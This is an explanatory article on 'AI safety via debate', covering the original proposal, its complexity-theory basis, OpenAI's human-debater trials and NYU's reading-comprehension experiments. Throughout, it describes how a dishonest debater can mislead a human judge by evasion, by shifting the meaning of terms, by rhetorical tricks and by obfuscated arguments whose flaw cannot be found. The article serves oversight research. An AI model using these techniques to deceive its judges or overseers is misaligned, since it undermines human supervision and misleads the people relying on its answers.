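# Testing AI debate with humans playing the debaters in natural language

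## Why people were asked to stand in for AI debaters

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training artificial intelligence (AI) systems on questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue for competing answers, and a human judge, who knows less about the question than they do, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Language models of the time could not argue well enough to test it, so researchers had people play the debaters. OpenAI ran such trials in 2019 and 2020. Researchers at New York University followed with experiments on written arguments in 2022 and live debates with practised debaters in 2023.

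### The debate game

A common way to train an AI system is to have people reward it for good behaviour. Irving and colleagues sorted tasks by how well people can supervise them. On easy tasks, a person can show the system what to do, for example by labelling a photograph. On harder ones, the person can only recognise success. Few people could control a simulated robot's joints to make it do a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed one. On still harder tasks, a person may miss the flaw in a wrong answer and reward it because it looks right. Another system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be flawed, and someone must then point that out. Debate turns this exchange into a game. It is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot check unaided.

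The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, so each plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge follows an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." During training, the systems would play against copies of themselves, as the program AlphaZero did to learn Go. After training, a user could stop at the second step and take the answer, since a debater trained this way should open with an answer it can defend.

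The paper's example is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob counters that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. It does not end when the judge feels certain, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali before Alice mentioned the passport and sure of Alaska just after. Alice also cannot avoid losing by switching to Hawaii, because her answer was Alaska and Bali was a good enough reply to it.

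Alice and Bob leave out most of what they could have discussed, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. Irving and colleagues pictured all the possible exchanges as a tree, with each debate following one path through it. If both debaters choose their best moves, that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between strong Go players is evidence about which opening moves are good. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that a transcript supports the winner's answer only if the loser played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms.

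The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, training a system to win also trains it to be honest. Irving and colleagues offered some evidence for the claim but no proof, and they called its truth in any particular setting an empirical matter. It is empirical because a person decides who wins. A judge who already believes a falsehood, or who cannot follow the argument, may reward the liar, and we cannot use game theory to work out how often that happens.

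Researchers are still testing the claim. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge AI-written debates about detective stories. They rewrote one side's speeches to include devices such as empty jargon and logical fallacies. In some debates that side accused the real culprit, and in others it accused an innocent suspect. Verdicts moved by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure applies to tricks that had already shown promise. Still, the result suggests that a dishonest debater can gain from rhetoric alone.

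The 2018 paper's theoretical argument for debate is an analogy with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. It replaces the judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, *H* can answer the questions in the class P. If one debater gives it a solution *x* to check, it can answer those in the larger class NP. If a second debater may then reply with *y*, the first wins when some *x* satisfies *H* against every possible *y*, written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1, where *q* is the question. Each further statement extends the formula, and with polynomially many statements debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, suppose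 Alice states how many primes lie below an enormous number and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, then so is either her count for the lower half or the count this implies for the upper half, and Bob says which. They keep halving the disputed range until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge, though limited, never makes an error.

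Later theory has eased part of this. In the original argument, the honest side could simulate exponentially many steps of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced rules under which a polynomial number is enough. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proved that the judge needs to inspect only a small number of bits of the exchange, which grows with the logarithm of the question's length. Their judge is still a machine that follows its program exactly, so the proof doesn't show how well a person would do the same job.

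### People in place of language models

In the only measured experiment in the 2018 paper, two programs debated which handwritten digit an image showed. They revealed pixels, one at a time, to an image classifier that acted as judge. The experiment involved no people or natural language. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest program chose the six pixels between them, the honest one won 88.9% of the games. The dishonest program had to name its false digit in advance, and without that rule the honest program's win rate fell to 74.4%.

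The eventual aim was debate in natural language because people use language to discuss abstract concepts, including subtle moral ones, as Irving explained in the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). But the dialogue systems of 2018 were far below human level, and OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that announced the paper, described language modelling as "insufficient for this task". Researchers could test debate between machines without natural language, as in the digit experiment, but they needed people as the debaters to test it in natural language.

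In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued for using people in place of AI debaters. They compared the idea to "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a person secretly operates what users take to be a computer, though here the substitution would not be secret. The finished method would still have a human judge, so an all-human debate tests a part of it that will remain. Running one also requires no expertise in machine learning. Barnes mentioned on the AXRP podcast that debate needs fewer people than amplification, the older proposal it grew out of, which breaks a question into a tree of subquestions. Acting out a tree of 30 subquestions takes 30 people, each unaware of the rest, while a debate takes three.

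Using people as debaters required two changes to the game, and later studies kept both. In the original game, both debaters may choose the same answer, so neither has to lie. But people may tell the truth simply because they are inclined to, and a debate between two truthful people doesn't test whether lying can win. Irving and colleagues therefore gave one debater the correct answer (the honest debater) and the other a wrong one (the dishonest debater). If the honest debater can beat any liar, including a skilled one, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to play optimally would become honest. A win over a clumsy liar is only weak evidence of this. For debates between specialists, Irving suggested finding two who agree on an answer and flipping a coin to decide which of them must argue against it.

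The other change was to give the debaters private information in place of greater ability. Debate is for AI systems that are more capable than their judge, and human debaters usually are not, so the researchers showed them something the judge could not see and limited how much of it they could pass on. They described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Such an information gap is easy to arrange, but it only approximates a gap in ability. A judge can usually understand a hidden page once someone shows it to them, but might not follow a far more capable system's argument even with everything in view. Now that AI models can debate, researchers can do without this substitute. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave their AI debaters no private material and relied on the models knowing more than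 lay judges about obscure scientific topics.

### The cat-or-dog game

The 2018 paper combined both changes in a small game. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge does not. One debater argues for the animal in the picture and the other for the wrong one. They may say anything and draw rectangles on the image, and the judge sees the rectangles on a blank background. Each debater may also reveal one pixel during the debate, and these pixels are the only information guaranteed to be true.

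The one pixel a debater can reveal is useful mainly as a threat. Suppose Alice says that a certain pixel is green. If that is false, Bob can reveal the pixel and win. If he doesn't, he has in effect admitted that she is right. Alice can therefore establish many facts without revealing anything. In the paper's example, she says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob cannot admit that it is an eye, so he says that the picture shows a dog in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie has to fit more of the surrounding picture, until the two disagree about a pixel that Bob cannot plausibly explain, and Alice reveals it.

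Irving and colleagues built a website for the game but played it only informally. They reported that lying was extremely difficult once players knew how to play, and that the honest debater usually won. They published no win counts and left formal experiments to future work.

The honest side's advantage may also not carry over to machines. OpenAI noted that its players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar. A detailed lie takes effort to construct, while the honest player only has to describe the image. Irving and Askell described how a judge could ruin the game by asking each debater to spend 15 seconds naming as many details of the image as possible. An AI system might lie as fluently as it tells the truth, so a trick that catches human liars is not evidence about debate between machines. Irving and Askell were wary of running a full version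 without help from people trained in experimental design.

### What the experiments had to find out

One question the 2018 paper left open about judges was whether argument can move people away from what they already believe. People tend to rate an argument by whether its conclusion seems true rather than by its logic, which psychologists call belief bias. Debate could make this worse, since a debater's rebuttal may rest on premises that both debaters accept and the judge rejects. The paper suggested training or majority votes among several judges as remedies. Carro and colleagues have since tested the question with AI debaters and human judges. The judges' share of correct answers rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while hearing a single expert argue for one answer brought no improvement.

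Another question was whether judges can follow arguments about concepts they do not know. Irving and colleagues imagined a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, which the debaters narrow down to one inference about "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who does not know these terms could still check that the conclusion follows from the premises. They expected this to make readers uneasy, and asked whether a dishonest debater might slip in a step that only looks logical. They also wanted to know whether debates converge, meaning that by the last statement, further argument would no longer change the judge's mind. Experimenters can measure this by asking for the judge's opinion during the debate.

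"AI Safety via Debate" raised a greater concern about moral questions, since someone could believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for ethics. The paper proposed choosing a subject on which people show a bias when they answer alone, then checking whether the bias changes as debates grow from one step to two or three. Irving and Askell later gave the example of a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 résumés under white-sounding or African American-sounding names and found that the names affected the rate of replies. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a reply, but most people agree that the name should not matter, so a debate has failed if the name still sways the judge.

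Irving and Askell put the aim of such experiments in one question: "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" Picking debaters at random would not answer it, because honesty might then win only because no debater was skilled at lying. Experimenters would have to train and select debaters before they could learn anything about judges. The article also listed nine criteria for a good task and compared the cat-or-dog game with them.

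| Criterion | Reason | Cat-or-dog game |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenters know the true answer | Otherwise they cannot score the judge | Meets it |
| The false answer is plausible | An obvious truth wins whatever the judge's ability | Meets it |
| The debaters know more than the judge | Otherwise direct questions are enough | Meets it |
| A full proof would exceed the debate's limit | Otherwise one debater could write it out | Meets it |
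| The judge can check some facts | Nobody can usefully debate an unseen coin flip | Meets it, through the pixels |
| Liars do not give themselves away | An AI system may lack human "tells" | Fails |
| Questions and participants are plentiful | Small samples prove little | Endless supply of images |
| The task involves a known bias (optional) | Debate might reduce the bias or amplify it | Fails |
| The task is realistic (ideally) | AI systems will face real questions | Fails |

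More realistic tasks pose a different problem, because the experts who know enough to debate them may be poor liars. Irving and Askell reported a few informal debates on theoretical computer science with a lay judge. In one, the judge said little and misunderstood the question. Irving, who was the honest debater, didn't notice, and the judge sided with the liar. In the next, on how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. Everyone who judged that debate, including several people who only read the transcript, identified the honest debater. Irving and Askell did not offer these games as data, but concluded from them that the structure of a debate matters a great deal. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that letting debaters see what the judge is thinking may also show them how to exploit the judge.

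Irving and Askell asked how well untrained people judge debates, whether training helps, and whether skill at judging one subject carries over to another. They suspected that debate would make judges above some threshold of ability better and amplify the errors of those below it. They said this was only an intuition, and they did not know on which side of the threshold most people fall.

Their main worry about the whole programme was a false positive, where the honest side wins because its human opponent lies badly, out of reluctance or lack of practice, but might not beat a trained AI system. OpenAI's trials began later in 2019, and in *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues trace them to both the 2018 proposal and this call for research on people.

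## OpenAI's trials of 2019 and 2020: finding failures and repairing the rules

Barnes and colleagues spent the second half of 2019 looking for rules under which a non-expert judge could get correct answers from experts. They ran debates between people, and when the dishonest debater won, they worked out how, changed the rules to prevent it and ran more debates. If a set of rules seemed reliable, they planned to test it with harder questions or offer a bounty to anyone who could break it. They hoped to end with either rules that withstood every attempt to break them or a clearly stated problem that showed why debate could not work for some kinds of question.

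The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a careful grasp of concepts but little calculation. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader must say whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the cube melts. (It stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water.) The team had also tried questions about a text of which the judge saw only extracts, but they preferred physics because it involves concepts unfamiliar to the judge. Some puzzles didn't work. In one, videos showed how a slinky behaves, but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation, so the debaters had nothing to argue from. Others had a reasonable case for a second answer, which the researchers noticed only when they tried to write the dishonest side.

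The team first planned a conventional experiment in which debaters would take turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, would judge the transcripts. The team would then compare the judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before seeing any information and after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But the workers rushed, so the researchers switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even with "very smart and motivated judges" who spent about an hour on them.

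The team therefore dropped the baselines and aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide. They wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, and this target was faster to check than a small improvement over a baseline.

### Evasion and recursion

In the free-text debates, the dishonest debater often won by avoiding clear answers. In a debate about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater avoided answering by asking what "the density varying" meant and adding a question of their own. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and both sides ended up repeating their most persuasive points.

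Barnes argued on AXRP that more careful reading would not solve this. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a judge who knows no physics cannot tell which accusation to pursue. The debaters know which one to pursue, so the rules should let them direct the debate to the mistake.

The team's repair was recursion, in which each new round concerns one disputed claim from the round before:

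1. Both debaters write an argument of two to four claims at the same time. Each argument may take up at most 250 characters.
2. Both debaters object to parts of the other's argument, again within 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

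A debater can no longer retreat to a stronger part of the argument, because the result depends on the narrow claim at the end. The rules also require both sides to build their own case. The team had noticed that dishonest debaters could break a problem down in a misleading way and then make only true statements within that framework. Honest debaters who spent the whole debate attacking such a framework did worse.

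The researchers told the judge to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. Under this assumption, a single exposed lie decides the debate, and the judge can accept anything both debaters agree on. The researchers knew the assumption might be false. This would not change the best strategy as long as honesty beat every dishonest strategy. But an AI system in training might start out far from honest, and they worried that a judge who made this assumption would not reward it for becoming slightly less dishonest.

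### Shifting meanings and cross-examination

The 250-character limit created a new problem by leaving little room to define terms. A dishonest debater could make a claim with two meanings, one true but useless to their case and the other useful but false. The debater defended the true meaning when the opponent attacked the claim, then switched to the false one when the opponent attacked the conclusion drawn from it. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under pressure.

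One debate was about an iceberg that floats in a tub and has a large air bubble inside it. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and "its displacement increases", so the water spills over. "Its displacement" could refer to the ice alone. More of the ice ends up below the waterline, but the water doesn't spill, because the ice fills space that the air bubble filled before. The phrase could also refer to the ice and the air together, and an increase in that total would make the water spill, but the total doesn't increase. Asking the debater which meaning they intended didn't reliably help, because by then the debater knew which part of the argument was under attack.

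Cross-examination removes that knowledge. Developers can save a copy of an AI debater at any moment, so the opponent may send a question of up to 200 characters to the copy saved just after the debater wrote the disputed words. That copy has not seen the later rounds, so it cannot fit its answer to them. The exchange takes place outside the main debate, and the opponent can show the judge the answer as evidence. Barnes said on the podcast that she had first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but this was impossible because a debate can branch in too many ways. The idea of questioning an earlier version came from a conversation with a colleague, Chelsea Voss.

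In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "its displacement" covers only the ice or the ice and the air.

- If the copy answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the final step. More ice below the waterline does not mean that the iceberg displaces more water in total.
- If the copy answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower. The air does not sink. It escapes.
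- If the copy refuses to answer or rejects both options, the honest debater rephrases the question. If the evasion continues, they show it to the judge.

A debater might also answer at random, so the rules let the opponent ask the same question roughly ten times and show the judge any contradiction. The team had an argument for why the honest debater should win in the first two cases, but for the third they only hoped that judges would punish evasion.

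Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the researchers designed two substitutes. The first is backtracking. If one debater gives an answer that surprises the other, both return to the round in which the disputed words appeared, settle what they meant and replay the debate. Backtracking requires good faith, because a losing debater could otherwise backtrack forever. The second substitute uses teams of two. A teammate who has seen only the earlier rounds answers the same question, and the other team wins if it can tell this answer from the debater's own. The researchers had not tested the team version when they described it in the first write-up.

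They also proved that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, even if the solution is exponentially long. In the earlier PSPACE argument, the debaters narrow a dispute about a long computation down to one step, which requires them to describe the computer's memory to the judge. If the memory is too large for the transcript, the descriptions become ambiguous, and the dishonest debater can reinterpret them as in the iceberg debate. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask saved copies of its opponent about single bits of the memory. If the answers are consistent, they amount to a fixed record of the whole computation, and the honest debater can find the step where that record goes wrong. The judge reads only the few bits involved in that step.

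The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that each knows how the other would answer. Barnes and colleagues also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that both debaters would want to keep. A dishonest debater would want its answers to be consistent across its own copies but unpredictable to its opponent, even though the opponent is a copy of the same model. The researchers expected this to make training unstable.

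### Further repairs in 2020

The work continued through 2020. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (December 2020), listed further problems and the changes they had made in response.

| Problem | Repair |
|---|---|
| Each claim is true, but together they mislead | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Some claims are neither clearly true nor clearly false, such as "The King of France is bald" | The judge chooses the better of two answers |
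| The dishonest debater keeps returning to the same question | Debaters pay part of their score to choose the next topic |
| An overconfident debater beats a careful one | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities |
| Debaters argue about what the puzzle means | A "question-definer", who cannot see the debate, settles it |
| Crowdworkers judge carelessly | Judges must pass a screening test |

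Letting debaters spend points to steer the debate favours the honest side, as Barnes explained on AXRP. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can spend points to steer towards it and win them back by exposing it. A dishonest debater who spends points searching a sound argument finds no mistake and loses them. The change in scoring addresses a different weakness, which is that counting wins would reward overconfidence. If something has a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, the dishonest answer will look better 98% of the time.

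The researchers accepted only judges who, on a screening test, answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. They wanted attentive people who would still find the debate puzzles hard. Judges who pass such a test are probably better reasoners than most people, so success with them would not have shown that an average person could judge the debates well.

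### Obfuscated arguments

The team found no rule to fix one remaining problem, in which the honest debater believes an argument is wrong but can't locate the flaw. Barnes came across an example while playing both debaters in a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction the two jets must reach equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one jet would reach farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. Recursion didn't help, because it requires the honest debater to say which claim is false.

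Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument: a long argument for a false conclusion whose error neither debater can locate. They showed how to build one in formal logic. Suppose the dishonest debater must defend a false statement *F*. They pick a statement *A* that, as far as either debater knows, has a 50% chance of being true, and make two claims:

- *A*
- *A* implies *F*

In formal logic, "*X* implies *Y*" is false only when *X* is true and *Y* is false. Since *F* is false, exactly one of the two claims is false. It is the first if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true. The honest debater knows this but doesn't know whether *A* is true, so they can't tell which claim to attack.

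The dishonest debater then defends each claim with two more. To support *A*, they pick another uncertain statement *B* and assert "*B* implies *A*" and "(*B* implies *A*) implies *A*". They support "*A* implies *F*" in the same way, using an uncertain statement *C*. Of the four resulting claims, exactly one is false:

| *A* | *B* or *C* | The false claim |
|---|---|---|
| False | *B* is true | *B* implies *A* |
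| False | *B* is false | (*B* implies *A*) implies *A* |
| True | *C* is true | *C* implies (*A* implies *F*) |
| True | *C* is false | (*C* implies (*A* implies *F*)) implies (*A* implies *F*) |

Each row is equally likely. Every further round of splitting doubles the number of claims, so after ten rounds there is one false claim among 1,024. An honest debater who guesses at each split has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know which claim is false.

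For physics, Barnes and Christiano described a looser version. The dishonest debater picks a claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say. After repeating this many times, the dishonest debater either ends up defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. As far as the researchers could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had studied. They wrote examples for puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

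A judge cannot reject all long arguments in which nobody can find an error, because honest arguments can look the same. For example, RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, and an honest debater can offer a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that the number has no prime factor below some value and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but cannot say which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater can then say that the honest debater's proof must also contain an error that they cannot locate. Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would fool a judge, since a proof about a primality test is much easier to check than a search for factors. They thought the physics arguments were harder to tell apart.

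In those cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater says is probably free of errors and the other says probably contains one. Any step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost any step in the dishonest one. When the researchers wrote out honest arguments for two puzzles, each had about 30 claims before they had expanded half of it. To side with the honest debater on the final claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

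Barnes and Christiano concluded that they had been too optimistic in hoping that debate could verify any conclusion supported by steps a person could follow, even if the full argument was far too long to read. The PSPACE and NEXP results that suggested this assume debaters with unlimited computing power. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, debate can establish only conclusions in MA, the class of problems with proofs short enough for a judge to check in polynomial time using random choices. In practice, the honest debater would have to be able to write out the whole argument, which experts often cannot do. A physicist, for example, may know from experience which approach to a problem works without being able to justify it to a layperson step by step.

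### Prover-estimator debate

Theorists later looked for rules that would withstand obfuscated arguments. Doubly-efficient debate (2023) avoids them by making one debater write out the complete argument, which may be too long to be practical. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that the problem returns when recursion is used to shorten the argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed a protocol that keeps recursion but gives the debaters different roles.

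The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, states how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and the next round concerns that subclaim. In each round, Alice gains points if Bob's new estimates are inconsistent with his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if the inconsistency is in the other direction. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates.

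Bob therefore never has to find the error. Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one. Bob's estimate for it is off by only 10 percentage points, so she gains little. Under the old rules, Bob would have had to pick the false subclaim himself.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice can secure a minimum expected reward against any Bob if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable. They also proved that Bob has a strategy that keeps a dishonest Alice's average reward lower, even if her argument is obfuscated, using computing power comparable to hers. The computation required rises exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, so the splits must stay small. Both guarantees concern average rewards over many questions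 and do not ensure a correct verdict in every debate.

Stability means that small errors in the subclaims cannot have a large effect on the main claim. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the main claim can be wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ = 4 regardless of the number of studies. The original preprint defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and joined the paper as authors in the July 2026 version.

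The protocol is of little help with arguments in which every step must hold. Training needs on the order of ρ^*d* debates, where *d* is the number of rounds, before honesty is rewarded noticeably better. For an honest argument that splits in two ten times and fails if any claim is false, ρ is 2, so training needs on the order of 2^10, or 1,024, debates, which is as many as there are claims to check. If Alice knows only unstable arguments for a true answer, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regarded this as erring on the side of safety and suggested that computers could check mathematical proofs separately.

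Barnes raised the same limitation in the forum discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary of the work. She praised the mathematics but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also did not believe the protocol solved her original examples. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what would happen if human judges had a consistent bias. Alice writes and chooses the subclaims, so she could steer towards the bias. Irving agreed that systematic human error could break the method. In reply to another question, he said the guarantee against a dishonest Alice depends on the two debaters being similar, because a much stronger Alice could hide flaws from Bob.

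Training models with the protocol has also proved hard. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried it on reading-comprehension questions with language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The estimates did not improve reliably. The prover barely changed during training and often produced subclaims unrelated to the main claim. Guan and Hou did not regard this as a refutation, because their models failed to learn even without deliberate obfuscation, so the experiment did not test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation.

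### How strong the evidence is

The OpenAI researchers published no judge accuracy figures in either write-up and did not say whether any version of the rules reached the 90% target. They had also dropped the comparison with judges who saw no debate. They tested the rules mostly among themselves, sometimes with one person playing both sides. On AXRP, Barnes said that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for the work and described it as fiddling around with the game to see what happened when people played it strategically.

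The trials give reasonable evidence that the failures are real, because one debate in which a debater beats an honest opponent by evasion is enough to show that the rules allow it. The evidence that the repairs work is weaker, since a rule can succeed in a few debates and fail once someone practises against it. The team said only that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical examples.

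The evidence on obfuscated arguments lies in between. The logical construction is valid, but it doesn't show how often people or AI systems could build convincing versions about real subjects. Barnes said on the podcast that the team had written and "eyeballed" a number of such arguments but had not robustly shown that the strategy works. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, she replied that nobody had tested this systematically. In the 2025 discussion, she acknowledged that the honest debaters might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

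Irving wrote in the same discussion that later experiments on scalable oversight had lacked the statistical power to detect the problem. Barnes favoured trials in which well-trained judges engage deeply and are required to reach the right answer very reliably. She objected to measuring a small advantage over a baseline because it takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow.

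## Experiments with written arguments, 2022

In 2022, researchers at New York University resumed comparing debate with a baseline, which OpenAI's team had stopped doing. They used about 200 judges and a much simpler form of debate. Writers who had read a story argued for a correct or an incorrect answer to a question about it. Judges later read these fixed texts and had a short time to search the story themselves.

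### Long stories and hurried judges

The questions came from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts. The texts average about 5,000 words, and most are science fiction stories. The question writers read each text in full and wrote four possible answers to every question.

Two groups then tested the questions. In one, five people per question each had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more to choose an answer. The other group read the whole text with no time limit. Questions that most of the hurried group got wrong counted as hard, and these made up about half of the total. Pang and colleagues also gave a sample of the questions to new readers without a time limit. The majority answer was correct on 93.5% of all questions in the sample and 89.1% of the hard ones.

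In this setup, reading time stands in for expertise. Sam Bowman, who led the NYU group, wrote in the forum post *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (2022) that the group wanted people to answer questions about a story reliably without spending the 20 minutes or so it takes to read it. People wrote the arguments because language models could not yet handle such long texts well.

### One argument for each answer

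In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and a tempting wrong one. A wrong option counted as tempting if at least three of the five hurried readers had chosen it or more than half of the unhurried readers had named it the best distractor.

The researchers hired 14 experienced writers. For each question, a writer defended one option in at most 500 characters and attached one to three snippets (short verbatim extracts from the story). For each judge who chose their answer, writers earned a bonus of 10 cents if the answer was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The published dataset contains 2,944 arguments about 112 passages, half of them for correct answers.

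One question asks what shows the humility of Si Pond, a space pilot. The correct answer is that he doesn't expect anyone at a fashionable bar to treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer is his behaviour at a banquet where he receives a gold watch. The writer defending the wrong answer quotes a line saying that Si would have preferred a more tangible reward, and argues that Si doesn't care about prestige. The quotation is genuine, so a judge can reject the argument only by working out that the line doesn't show humility.

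The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk. They could read the question and both options for as long as they liked, then had 90 seconds with the story and any other material. Clicking on a snippet took them to its place in the story. Each worker judged questions under three conditions, but never the same question twice:

- the story alone
- the story and the snippets
- the story, the snippets and the arguments

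Judges were most accurate with the story and the snippets, and least accurate with the story alone. Adding the arguments to the snippets did not improve accuracy. The order was the same whether the researchers counted the questions that all three judges got right or those that at least two got right.

Parrish and colleagues also broke accuracy down by how the wrong option had qualified. About half of the questions met both criteria.

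| Why the wrong option qualified | Story alone | With snippets | With snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both criteria | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers chose it | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Unhurried readers named it the best distractor | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

In every row, accuracy was between 1.6 and 4.6 percentage points lower with the arguments than with snippets alone. The researchers interpreted this as no clear effect rather than as evidence of harm. The benefit of the snippets is more surprising, since writers defending wrong answers had chosen many of them. Pointing hurried readers to the relevant pages seems to help even when some of the guidance comes from someone trying to mislead them.

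### Why the arguments did not help

Many judges may have paid the arguments little attention. The median judge took 54 seconds with snippets alone and 57 seconds with snippets and arguments. Two arguments can run to 1,000 characters, which is hard to read in three extra seconds, so judges must have skimmed them, skipped them or spent less time on the story.

A survey of 91 judges supports this. In it, 51 said they used the arguments, 21 said they had ignored them from the start or given up on them after finding them too misleading, and 19 fit neither group. Judges who reported reading the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. Mistrust is reasonable when one of the two arguments is always for a wrong answer, but a judge who ignores both also loses any help the honest argument could give.

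The judges also responded to features that had little to do with the truth. Every ten extra words in an argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, although arguments for correct answers were not longer than arguments for wrong ones. Each extra snippet made judges 4.2 points more likely to choose the answer when they saw the arguments, and 2.8 points more likely when they did not.

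More time would probably not have solved the problem, since accuracy hardly changed across pilot rounds with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the writers had worked independently. Neither writer pointed out the flaws in the other's case, so the judge had to find them alone.

Bowman called the result "a very slight update" towards thinking that debate is difficult to use in practice. In the comments under the post, he said that single-turn debate would need an extremely careful judge, which the time limit ruled out. Christiano strongly suspected that debates with more turns could handle these questions, and said that their failure to do so would be significant evidence about debate or human reasoning.

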